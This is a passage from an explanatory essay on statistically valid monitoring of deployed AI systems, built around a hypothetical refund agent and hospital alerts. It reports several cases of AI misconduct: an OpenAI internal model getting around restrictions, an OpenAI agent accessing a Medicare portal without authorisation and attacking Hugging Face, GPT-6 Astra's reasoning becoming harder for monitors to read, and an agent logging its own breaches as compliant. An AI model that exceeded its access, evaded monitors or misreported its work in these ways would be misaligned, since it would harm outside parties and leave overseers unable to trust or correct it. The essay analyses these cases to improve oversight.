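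One solution is to divide the 5% among the twelve tests. The retailer would then act only after nine breaches in 3,000 reviews, instead of seven. In any one month, the chance of catching an agent with twice the permitted rate would fall from 39% to 15%, and the 5% would be used up after a year.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper about research on the inner workings of models, divides the 5% over an unlimited number of looks. The first look gets 3%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%, and the shares keep shrinking so that they never add up to more than 5%. The twelfth look gets only 0.02%, so the test can detect a late failure only if it is very clear.

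A sequential test avoids this by carrying the evidence forward. The analyst starts with a score of 1. Each month, she calculates how many times more likely that month's result would be if the agent broke policy in 2 of every 1,000 decisions than if it did so in 1, and multiplies the score by that ratio. If she reviews 3,000 decisions and finds x breaches, the ratio is about 2ˣ/20, so six breaches multiply the score by 3.2 and three multiply it by 0.4. She raises the alarm when the score reaches 20.

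If reviewers find six breaches in each of three months, the score rises to 3.2, then 10, then 32. The sequential test raises the alarm in the third month, although no single month had the seven breaches that a separate test of each month requires.

The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets. As long as the agent is at the limit, the score does not grow on average, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This guarantee, called Ville's inequality, holds however often the analyst looks and whenever she stops. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes it and contrasts it with ordinary confidence intervals, which are valid only at a sample size chosen in advance.

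The drawback is that a long acceptable period lowers the score so much that the test becomes slow to detect a later problem. After a year with three breaches in each sample, the score would be about 0.00002. If the agent then doubled its breach rate, the alarm would take about another year. Analysts can deal with this by restarting the test regularly, but they then have to accept an occasional false alarm. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, an older method with a similar purpose, adds up departures from the expected rate and never lets good results take the total below zero.

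*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using CUSUM charts and sequential tests to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge on randomly chosen cases. The retailer could track its classifier the same way. If disagreements on proper decisions rose, the retailer would learn that specificity had slipped from 99% to 98.5% before anyone used the wrong figure in the correction. The paper also advises checking the fallback before switching off a judge that blocks unsafe outputs, since switching it off may remove a safeguard.

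### Changes in the data and losses of performance

The retailer cannot tell from an alarm what has changed. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, studies this problem with models that predict which homeowners will pay off their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, so the model predicts the wrong total even if it still ranks borrowers correctly. Xu tests the ranking separately from the total by taking each month's total as given. If 300 of 20,000 loans were paid off, one test checks whether they were the loans with the high scores, and another checks whether 300 was the expected number.

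Xu applied the tests to two models, one retrained every January and one kept frozen, using American mortgage records from 2016 to 2025 after fixing the analysis on earlier years. The test of the total raised an alarm for both models in January 2018. A running score like the analyst's, used to test whether the link between scores and early repayment had weakened too far, stayed below 20 for both. A more sensitive test with monthly restarts detected a weaker link in the frozen model in April 2018. Under its assumptions, that test raises a false alarm no more than once every 20 months on average.

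Using the same data, Xu simulated months in which the link between scores and repayment never changed. For the retrained model, these simulations reproduced 70% of the monthly variance in ranking accuracy from 2016 on, though the uncertainty is wide (48% to 100%). A team that investigated every dip on its dashboard would have spent much of its time on noise.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for separate tests in medicine. They distinguish three ways in which data can change, each of which has a counterpart at the retailer:

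- **Covariate shift:** the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. More customers ask about gift orders in December.
- **Label shift:** the mix of right answers changes. A faulty batch of coats means that more requests deserve a refund.
- **Concept drift:** the right answer changes for the same input. The retailer shortens its return period from 60 days to 30.

A test for changed data compares the distributions before and after release. A performance test checks whether accuracy has fallen by more than an agreed margin, or below a fixed minimum. The data can change without reducing accuracy. If gift orders rose from 5% to 5.5% of 40,000 monthly requests, a standard test would report a significant change, even if the agent handled gift orders perfectly. A shorter return period, by contrast, can make the agent's decisions wrong while the requests look the same as before.

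Dolin and colleagues would test for changed data first, test performance only if they found a change, and then look for the patients it affected. This order reduces the need for labels, the verified right answers that a performance test requires, because a test for covariate shift uses only the inputs. The order is risky for the refund agent because the developer can replace the underlying model overnight, and performance may then fall even though neither the requests nor the right answers have changed. The retailer should test performance every month, whatever the data test shows. Dolin and colleagues exclude generative models such as chatbots from their proposal and acknowledge that these bring additional problems.

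In their performance test, the system is also assumed to meet its minimum until the data show otherwise, so a poor system will usually pass when there are few labels. A hospital that wants evidence of safety would have to assume that the system falls below the minimum until the data show otherwise. The retailer would have to do the same for disclosed addresses.

They suggest two main ways to reduce the number of labels needed. In active labelling, experts check the cases they expect to learn most from, often those where the model is least certain. The retailer could have staff examine refunds where the agent hesitated between two policy rules. Finding 30 breaches among 1,000 such cases would not mean the overall rate was 3%, because the cases were not a random sample. The other way is to use a surrogate label, an easier measurement that tends to go with the true outcome. A hospital might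 use readmission within 30 days instead of a 90-day outcome, and the retailer might use a courier's proof of delivery to judge a claim that a parcel was lost. Surrogates can become less reliable, for example if couriers start leaving parcels with neighbours, so someone still has to check them against true outcomes occasionally.

### How much of this happens in practice

Dolin and colleagues cite a review as finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. The review covered 692 devices, and the 9% are the 62 whose public approval documents contained a prospective study for that purpose. Some makers of the other devices may monitor them without saying so in those documents, but a hospital can't tell from the public record which ones do.

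In a 2026 study, Shah and colleagues followed an AI agent that turns recorded medical consultations into updates to the patient's chart. Over three months, clinicians sent 107 comments, which helped the team find failures such as attributing a father's psychiatric history to the patient. The share of comments that reported errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December, while engineers fixed the problems. But like the retailer's complaints file, the comments leave out mistakes nobody reported, and the share may have fallen simply because clinicians tired of complaining.

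Hospitals can also collect the data they need automatically. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system that logs the input, output, time, model version and clinician's response each time a model analyses an image. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study, used CUSUM charts to look for changes in how often chest X-ray software reported each finding. It adjusted only for patients' age and sex, so a rise in reports of pneumonia could still be due to sicker patients rather than a change in the software.

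Researchers have mostly tested the stronger statistical methods outside live services. Xu used historical mortgage records, and Zhang, Cai and colleagues used image, language-model and telecommunications tasks. None of these studies reports how many alarms a sequential test raised in a live service, how many were false, and how much sooner it detected real failures than complaints did. A retailer that adopts such a test can rely on the mathematics for the false-alarm rate if its sample is random, but it will have to measure for itself how quickly the test detects the failures it cares about.

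### Privacy and harms outside the log

A reviewer who decides a refund case from scratch has to read the customer's messages and see what she bought. Privacy rules may limit who can do that and for how long. FAMOS kept its raw data for only 30 days. At one site, the researchers extracted the study data after that and could not repeat part of the analysis.

The retailer would have a similar problem if it deleted conversations after 30 days and drew October's sample on 2 November, because the first conversations of October would already be gone. It could instead select about 100 decisions at random each day and keep only those until the review is finished. This would protect the sample while keeping fewer than a tenth of the month's conversations past 30 days.

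Refusals are harder to handle. Suppose the customers behind 10% of the decisions refuse to let staff read their messages. Reviewers check 3,000 of the other 36,000 decisions and find no breach. The agent could still have broken policy in 2% of the 4,000 decisions they couldn't see. That would be 80 breaches, twice the limit, and checking more of the visible decisions would not reveal them. The analyst should report that the result covers 90% of decisions. For the rest, she could compare payment totals or refusal rates without reading any messages.

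Some harms don't show up in any one organisation's records. If a fraudster makes one £40 claim at each of 50 shops that use the same agent, each shop sees one ordinary refund, but together they lose £2,000. The shops could find the pattern by comparing claims, but they would have to share information about customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. In medicine, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* expresses the hope that monitoring will eventually extend beyond a model's output to patients' health, which may depend on treatment at several hospitals over many years.

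Other customers never enter the log. Someone who hears that the agent refuses everybody may send back a coat without asking for a refund. Her case is not among the 40,000 decisions, so no sample of them can include it. The retailer could find such customers by comparing the parcels returned to its warehouse with the refund requests.

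## Choosing and revising the priority questions

Every check takes staff time, and a retailer can think of far more questions than it can pay people to answer. Suppose its staff, the refund agent's developer and a consumer group suggest thirty questions, and the budget covers six. Someone has to choose the six and later decide when to replace one of them.

### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists rank questions by their value of information, an idea that Ronald Howard set out in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Information is worth the losses it helps someone avoid, and it can only do that by changing a decision. A simple version of the calculation is:

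value of asking = (chance that the answer changes the decision × loss avoided) − cost of answering

For example, two of the thirty suggestions come from an engineer who wants to know whether any fault would let fraudsters collect the same refund repeatedly, and a shop manager who wants to know whether the agent overpays on gift orders.

| | Repeated refunds | Gift orders |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer changes the decision | 2% | 30% |
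| Loss avoided if it does | £5,000,000 | £100,000 |
| Chance × loss | £100,000 | £30,000 |
| Cost of answering | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Value of asking | £80,000 | £10,000 |

The engineer's question is worth eight times as much as the manager's, even though the manager's is fifteen times as likely to lead to a change. If the retailer had already decided to send all gift orders to staff, it would waste the whole £20,000 on the manager's question, however interesting the answer.

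The calculation assumes the answer will be right. If the engineer's investigation would miss half of such faults, the chance of a useful answer drops to 1% and the value of asking drops to £30,000.

The cost of a question also depends on what else is on the list, because the sample is usually the main expense and several questions can share one. A third suggestion, about refunds that take too long to arrive, might have a 10% chance of avoiding a £50,000 loss. That is worth £5,000, which doesn't justify a £20,000 study. But if reviewers are already reading the sampled cases and the extra check costs £2,000, the retailer gains £3,000 on average by adding it.

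The retailer also has to decide whose losses count. When the agent refuses a valid claim, the retailer keeps the customer's money, so a formula that counts only the retailer's losses will always rank a question about wrongful refusals last.

### Harms that nobody can put a probability on

The engineer's question ranks first only because of the 2% estimate. It would still rank above the manager's at any figure above 0.6%, so the estimate could be three times too high without changing their order. But a shop that has never had this kind of fraud has no records to show whether the figure should be 2% or 0.2%. At 0.2%, the value of asking is minus £10,000 and the question drops off the list.

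For harms like this, an organisation can fall back on three things that people can judge without a probability: the severity of the harm, its irreversibility, and the size of the gap in knowledge. Irreversibility matters because a shop can recover some wrong payments, but nobody can take back a customer's new address once the agent has given it to a violent former partner. The Polish requests that the developer never tested are an example of a gap in knowledge.

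Turning such judgements into scores and multiplying them can rank a minor problem above a deadly one. Engineers did this for decades in failure mode and effects analysis, which rates each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A deadly failure with scores of 10, 2 and 2 gets 40 points, while a moderate nuisance with three scores of 4 gets 64. In 2019, the car industry's handbook replaced the multiplication with a table that gives severity the most weight.

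The retailer could do something similar by reserving two of its six places for questions about the severe and irreversible harms it knows least about. A fair objection is that anyone could claim a place by inventing a catastrophe. A reserved question should therefore still name an observation that is practical to make and a decision that would follow from it. For example, the retailer could ask "Has the agent sent any customer's address to another person?" rather than "Could the agent ruin us?"

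### Learning agendas

The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 requires large US government agencies to publish the policy questions they want to answer. Each agency does this in a plan, usually called a learning agenda, that covers at least four years and is part of its strategic plan. The learning agenda also lists the data and methods the agency expects to use and any obstacles, including laws that keep it from data it needs.

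The head of the agency must consult the public, other agencies, state and local governments, and researchers outside government. Guidance from the White House budget office tells agencies to revisit the agenda at least once a year and update it as needed. A separate annual plan describes the evaluations they will carry out.

The Act sets no maximum number of questions, so each agency decides how many to keep. Although the US Agency for International Development (USAID) worked in about a hundred countries, it listed only thirteen questions in its 2019 agenda and nine in the one for 2022 to 2026. The government closed USAID, including the office that was supposed to answer the nine questions, in July 2025, more than a year before the second agenda was due to end.

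The consultation and the list of obstacles are worth copying. A retailer that writes "we cannot see what happens to customers who give up" has at least recorded that nobody is monitoring this. But the Act doesn't require an agency to say what it will do in response to each possible answer. Many agencies therefore ask how they can improve something, and no particular finding obliges them to act.

### The National Intelligence Priorities Framework

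American intelligence agencies have a harder problem, because almost anything in the world could matter to somebody in government. Their National Intelligence Priorities Framework pairs topics, such as weapons proliferation, with countries and armed groups, and gives a priority to the combinations that matter. The Director of National Intelligence manages the framework with input from the intelligence agencies and the departments that use their work. The president approves the list of priorities, which is secret.

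Thomas Fingar, who oversaw intelligence analysis from 2005 to 2008, recalls in *Reducing Uncertainty* (2011) that almost 2,300 issues had a priority when he took over. One of his first instructions was to reduce that number. Customers of intelligence had good reasons to add items but little reason to remove them.

Presidential Policy Directive 28 (2014) addresses this for signals intelligence, the interception of communications. Every department that takes part in setting priorities must review its own requests each year and advise the director whether to keep each one. Departments therefore have to justify keeping an old question, whereas most organisations keep one until somebody argues against it. The retailer could apply the same rule each January and drop any question whose owner can't name a decision it might still change.

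A 2022 executive order added a check on how these priorities are chosen. Before the director presents the framework to the president, the civil liberties officer in the director's office must assess whether each priority serves a legitimate purpose for signals intelligence and takes account of privacy. If the director disagrees with the assessment, the director must give the president both views. A retailer could similarly let its internal auditor attach a dissent to its list of six questions. This would take almost no effort, and if the auditor objected to dropping the question about refusals, for example, the board could ask why it was dropped.

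### When to reopen a question

Between annual reviews, certain events should make the owner look at a question again.

| Trigger | At the retailer | What to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The developer replaces the underlying model overnight | Whether earlier results still say anything about the agent |
| New permission | The agent may now issue gift cards | Which decisions the question covers, and the size of the possible loss |
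| Incident | Another shop reports that the same agent paid one refund forty times | Whether any question on the list would have caught it, and whether old logs show it here |
| Lost data source | The courier stops sharing delivery records | Whether reviewers can still recognise a breach |
| Long-stable answer | The agent has stayed below its limit for two years | Whether to ask less often |

The last row is based on the value of information. Suppose a monthly check costs £20,000 and, after two good years, the analyst estimates a 5% chance that next month's answer will avoid a £100,000 loss. That answer is worth only £5,000, so it makes more sense to ask quarterly and return to monthly checks after any of the other four events. But an answer can also stay the same because the check has stopped working. Before the retailer cuts back, it should add a few known breaches to the sample and see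 whether the reviewers find them.

### Changing a threshold after the result is in

People can use revision to escape an unwelcome answer. Suppose the agent commits 55 breaches in May against a limit of 40, and the developer proposes raising the limit to 60 because a sale brought in unusually difficult requests. That may be a reasonable argument, but if the retailer can raise the limit whenever the agent exceeds it, the limit has no effect. Medical researchers register the main outcome of a trial before seeing any results for much the same reason.

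A few rules make this harder to do:

- The retailer first carries out the decision that the old limit requires. A new limit applies only to months that haven't started.
- The written reason must be one that would have justified the change after a good month too. A doubling in the cost of staff approval qualifies, but an unusual May does not.
- Somebody who gains nothing from the agent's savings approves the change, as the FDA does when a manufacturer wants to alter a study.
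- The old limit stays in the log, and the analyst reports against both for a while.

The retailer might let a stricter limit take effect immediately, since few people tighten a limit to hide a failure. But if limits could only get stricter, the retailer would eventually withdraw good agents for trivial lapses, so it needs a regular date on which anyone may argue for a looser limit.

Three episodes at OpenAI in 2026 show how well these triggers and rules work in real cases, though only one involves a model that customers could use.

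### A monitor for whole sequences of actions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited use within the company, the model got around restrictions in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and restored limited access after adding safeguards.

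OpenAI's main change was to also ask, "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" The earlier controls checked each action separately, but a series of acceptable steps could still produce a result that nobody would have approved, as would happen if the refund agent split one large refund into several small ones. The new monitor checks the whole sequence and can pause the work and alert the user.

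Here the incident trigger worked as it should. It exposed a fault that no change of threshold could have fixed, because the monitor was checking the wrong unit. But a new unit also needs a new threshold, because an error rate that was tolerable for single actions would make long sessions nearly unusable. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless actions, it will interrupt about 18% of harmless sessions of 200 actions and about 86% of those of 2,000 actions.

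To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI published no counts, so readers can't calculate a detection rate. The reruns were also inexact, because the model did not always attempt the same thing again.

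OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has kept adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions, without, it says, weakening the safeguards. Anyone who runs a monitor has to make such adjustments, but they also mean changing a threshold after seeing the results, under pressure from users who want fewer interruptions. A fixed set of recorded failures would help if every new version had to catch at least as many of them as the last, but OpenAI states no such rule. It also lets users decide whether an alarm was false and the work can continue, even though they have an interest in getting the result.

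### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent looking for figures on medical spending gained unauthorised access to a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, and *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports the public announcement.

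| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
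| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) reports that the access occurred "during internal training and evaluation". According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was experimental, OpenAI never intended to release it, and it ran without the full safeguards of the public products. Because no released product was involved, the case falls outside monitoring after release as Rao and colleagues define it.

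A question about "our deployed models" would have missed the Medicare access for the same reason. On 20 July, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it restored access to its long-running model. That statement covered one model's use inside the company. The Medicare access had happened a month earlier, and no one had noticed the evidence in the records of training and evaluation runs. A better question would cover every model that can reach an outside system, whether or not it has been released.

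The delay has two parts with different remedies. For up to 54 days, OpenAI did not know about the access. It found out only because its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, which led it to search its older records. Information Age reports that the search covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The July incident could reopen the question because OpenAI had kept the data, but waiting for a later incident to prompt a search is a slow way to find an earlier one.

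OpenAI then knew about the incident for at least another 29 days without telling the Australian government. A reporting deadline can shorten only this second part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within five days of recording the incident, its notice would have arrived by 17 August, still 59 days after the access, instead of 10 September. A threshold for telling outsiders also has to specify whom to tell. OpenAI wrote to a general inbox, and the prime minister's office and the country's cyber security coordinator heard nothing for another nine days.

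The first answer also needed correcting. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords and similar secrets), but IT-Online's account of OpenAI's later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Early findings in an investigation are often wrong, which is a reason to report them early, date them, and say when the next version will follow.

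A separate question could have covered Services Australia, since its systems did not detect the intrusion either. Jose and Thomas report that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to examine both that failure and OpenAI's silence.

Australia has agreed to consider a deadline for AI safety reporting but has not yet set one. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) announces a mandate. However, the recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks such incidents. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review in November but did not publish the findings behind them.

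OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the access and called staff to an urgent review. It could test that claim by running the June records through the current system and publishing the result. Outsiders may soon be able to check too, because *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems.

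### When a monitor's source gets worse

The third case does involve a product, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release to selected customers in September 2026. Like other recent models, Astra writes out its reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI's automatic monitors read this text for signs of misconduct. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's report of a "substantial decrease", compared with earlier models, in how much monitors can learn from the reasoning.

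OpenAI qualifies these findings in its safety overview. They rest largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. It has seen no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking text, and the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Its evaluations also suggest that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still says it takes the trend seriously.

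In live use, it is hard to tell whether a system is behaving better or its monitoring is getting worse. The invented example below counts violations per million tasks.

| | Old model | New model, better behaved | New model, worse behaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 100 | 80 | 120 |
| Share the monitor catches | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Violations flagged | 90 | 48 | 72 |

Flags fall in both new columns, so a team that watched only the flags would report an improvement even if violations had risen by a fifth. OpenAI's evaluations suggest the middle column is correct, but the team could not have learned that from the monitor alone.

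This is a partial loss of a data source, though nothing on a dashboard goes blank. The team has to measure again what share of violations the monitor catches and recalculate its threshold. If it had promised to act at 100 real violations, it used to act at 90 flags and should now act at 60. Leaving the threshold at 90 would quietly weaken that promise. The change still satisfies the rule about written reasons, because the drop in the monitor's performance would justify it whatever the latest count was.

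A monitor can also use evidence other than a model's written reasoning. In its research, OpenAI lists the model's actions, outputs and internal activity as well, and treats monitorability as a property of both the monitor and the model. A company whose safety case depended on written reasoning alone would have to reopen it when a model like Astra arrived, while a company that had also logged actions could rely more on those logs.

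### Looking without a question

The long-running model's misbehaviour is also good evidence for people who distrust fixed lists. Nobody had asked about whole sequences of actions until it happened, and OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Rao and colleagues give three purposes for monitoring. One is to confirm that a system works as expected, but the other two are to track unforeseen outputs and to find unexpected consequences.

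Open-ended search partly answers this objection. The best-known tool is Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. A program then groups similar summaries, and the model gives each group a title and description. Clio discards groups with too few users. Without reading any conversations, analysts can browse the remaining groups and see, for example, that many people ask about interpreting dreams.

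Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it recovered the topics with 94% accuracy. In real use, it revealed a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. Checking conversations individually would have missed the network because no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Clio also showed that some existing checks had flagged harmless requests, such as help with a CV, and others had missed harmful text that users asked the model to translate.

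Others have since adapted the idea. Google researchers built Urania (2025), which produces similar summaries with a mathematical guarantee that one person's conversation can hardly affect the result. Transluce's Docent (2025) lets researchers search and group records of AI agents' work, which often run to thousands of lines. Anthropic has used Clio for a series of reports on the economic uses of its models.

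These tools are good at finding things that many people do, but much worse at finding something that happens once. Clio's minimum group size protects users' privacy, but it would also hide a lone conversation in which the refund agent gave away an address. The Medicare access was a single event among an enormous number of runs. Internal training runs have no customers whose privacy needs protecting, so a developer can search those records without a minimum group size and has less excuse for missing rare events there.

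Search also produces false discoveries. Suppose an analyst compares 200 groups of conversations with the previous month and flags any change that had at most a 5% chance of arising by accident. In a month when nothing has changed, she will still flag about ten groups. She should treat each flagged change as a suggestion and test it on data she hasn't looked at yet.

Nobody can estimate the chance of finding something they haven't thought of, so the value of information can't be used to decide how much time to spend looking through conversations with no question in mind. A fixed allowance is more practical. The retailer might give its analyst two days a month. Suppose she notices in October that customers who mention a funeral often get refunds the policy doesn't allow. The retailer writes a question about it and sets the threshold before anyone draws November's sample. The list has only six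 places, so the owner of its weakest question has to explain why that question should stay instead of the new one.

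## When the system helps to make the records used to judge it

To judge an AI system, a monitor needs ground truth, the best available record of what really happened. Some systems influence that record. A hospital alert can lead doctors to prevent the event it predicted, so a correct prediction looks like a false alarm. The hospital's records are true, but they describe patients whose treatment the alert has changed, so the hospital needs a better comparison. A retailer's refund agent that keeps its own log can record a mistake as a correct decision. Because that log is wrong, the retailer needs a different source.

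### Alerts that prevent what they predict

Suppose a hospital uses software to flag patients likely to deteriorate. In one month, the software flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients. With ordinary care, 200 of the 1,000 would deteriorate, but the alerts prompt extra treatment that halves this number.

| | With ordinary care | With treatment after an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
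| Other patients who deteriorate | 90 of 9,000 | 90 of 9,000 |
| Share of all deteriorating patients who had an alert | 69% | 53% |

The software is as good as before, but its precision, the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, appears to have halved. It also seems to miss more of the patients who deteriorate. If the hospital had promised to switch the software off when precision fell below 15%, it would now do so, and the number of patients who deteriorate would rise from 190 a month to 290.

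Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict (*Performative Prediction*, 2020). Their example shows that this can make a bad model look accurate. A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Suppose the applicant's risk would be 10% at the normal rate, but the model predicts 20% and the higher rate then raises the risk to 20%. The bank's records will appear to confirm the prediction.

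For a system whose output people act on, a sensible default assumption is that its predictions are performative. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes further and claims that performative predictions occur whenever a model makes predictions about people. That is too strong, since a risk score that nobody sees can't change anything.

In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the model with the smallest expected error on a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that result when people act on its predictions, the performative risk is the model's expected error on those data:

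PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Z is a case, with its features and outcome, and ℓ measures the model's error on that case. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped produce would give the same model.

Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on how people respond to its predictions. Suppose doctors give flagged patients extra treatment in proportion to their predicted risk, so that the share who deteriorate is 20% minus half the prediction. A prediction of 20% leads to an outcome of 10%. The retrained model predicts 10%, doctors give less extra treatment, and the outcome rises to 15%. The next rounds give 12.5% and 13.75%, and the figures settle at 13.3%, where prediction and outcome agree. Even this stable model could mislead a doctor, because 13.3% is the risk for a patient who gets the extra treatment, and the risk without it is still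 20%.

Suppose doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 15% and nobody below it. If the model predicts 20%, they treat, and 10% of patients deteriorate. The retrained model predicts 10%, so they stop treating, and 20% deteriorate. With each retraining, the prediction will keep switching between the two figures. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles down if certain conditions hold. An all-or-nothing alert breaks one of them, because it lets a small change in the model cause a large change in the data.

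Vaid and colleagues (2023) estimated the size of the problem in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*. Using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two American health systems, they simulated doctors who acted on a model's predictions with varying diligence and success. With sensitivity held at 90%, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining. A model for deaths also did 8% to 15% worse if they built it after a kidney-injury model had come into use. These figures depend on the treatment effects they assumed. They concluded that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model, because otherwise nobody can later separate the patients whose care it influenced from the rest.

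The AI Act covers part of this problem. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, which it describes as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". That wording doesn't cover a hospital alert that never retrains, even though its apparent precision still halves. Its developer would have to address the distortion in the monitoring plan that Article 72 requires.

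### How to measure an alert that doctors act on

The hospital wants to know what share of flagged patients would deteriorate with ordinary care. If a patient has received the extra treatment, nobody can observe whether they would have deteriorated without it.

The most direct solution is to hide some alerts at random. If the hospital withholds 100 of its 1,000 alerts a month, about 20 of those patients should deteriorate, and if only ten do, the software has probably got worse. But ten of the 20 would have stayed well if their doctors had seen the alert. Over a year, the hospital would learn the true precision to within about 2.3 percentage points, and about 120 patients would deteriorate because their alerts were hidden.

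Whether a hospital can justify hiding alerts to keep their effects out of its statistics depends on how much it already knows about their benefit. Adams and colleagues (2022), in Nature Medicine, studied a sepsis alert called TREWS in 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, all of whom the alert had identified before they were given antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment for how ill the patients were. The trial was not randomised, and clinicians may respond faster to some kinds of patient than to others. Still, a hospital with that evidence would find it hard to justify hiding alerts for the sake of its statistics alone. The case for hiding an alert is much stronger when nobody has shown that it helps, because comparing patients with and without the alert would also show whether they benefit from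 it at all.

A staged launch allows a comparison without taking alerts away from hospitals that already have them. Kaiser Permanente, an American health organisation, introduced a deterioration alert at 19 hospitals one after another. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar and colleagues (2020) compared patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals with the system with those who reached it at hospitals still waiting for it. Deaths within 30 days were 16% lower where staff received the alerts. Once every hospital has the system, none are left for comparison, so this method can't answer a question that comes up again every month.

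A hospital can also look at flagged patients to whom doctors chose not to give extra treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) considers this approach for TREWS, which estimates a patient's risk under standard care. But doctors don't choose these patients at random. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 flagged patients are severely ill, with a 30% risk under standard care, and 500 are mildly ill, with a 10% risk. Doctors give extra treatment to 90% of the severe cases and half of the mild ones. Of the remaining patients, 15 of the 50 severe cases and 25 of the 250 mild ones deteriorate. That is 40 in 300, or 13.3%, whereas 20% of all flagged patients would have deteriorated under standard care.

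Causal adjustment corrects the figure by giving untreated patients more weight if patients like them are usually treated. Each untreated severe case counts ten times (1 ÷ 0.1) and each untreated mild case twice (1 ÷ 0.5). The weighted total is 15 × 10 + 25 × 2, or 200 in 1,000, which is correct. The method works only if the chart contains whatever the doctors based their choice on. If they treated the patients who looked grey and nobody wrote that down, the weights will be wrong. The method also fails if the doctors treated every severe case, because there are then no untreated severe cases to weight.

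*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* shows that under some conditions a hospital can do without the weights. An analyst can still detect a change in the software from a biased figure if the bias stays the same from month to month. But the bias would change if doctors came to trust the alert more. If they treated 98% of the severe cases instead of 90%, the rate among untreated patients would fall from 13.3% to 10.8% with no change in the software, and an analyst could mistake that drop for a fault in the alert.

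*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) compares six monitoring procedures in simulations of a model that predicts unplanned readmissions. Each procedure pairs one of three choices of what to detect with data from either routine care or deliberate experiments. The paper generally advises defining the effect of interest in causal terms first, since this determines which data can answer the question. For the hospital, that may mean dropping precision as a measure, because the decision to keep the alert depends on whether patients do better with it.

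### An agent that keeps its own log

None of these remedies helps the retailer, whose agent can copy its own mistakes into the log, as it did with the parcels it wrongly recorded as damaged. If 1% of the refund agent's 40,000 monthly decisions break policy and the agent logs 80% of those breaches as compliant, a monitor that uses only the log will count 80 breaches (0.2%) instead of 400.

That is still above the retailer's limit of 1 in 1,000, so this agent would lose its authority. An agent with 160 breaches would keep its authority, because only 32 would appear in the log. By relying on the log, the retailer has raised its limit from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 without anyone deciding to. A bigger sample of log entries wouldn't help, since it would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure.

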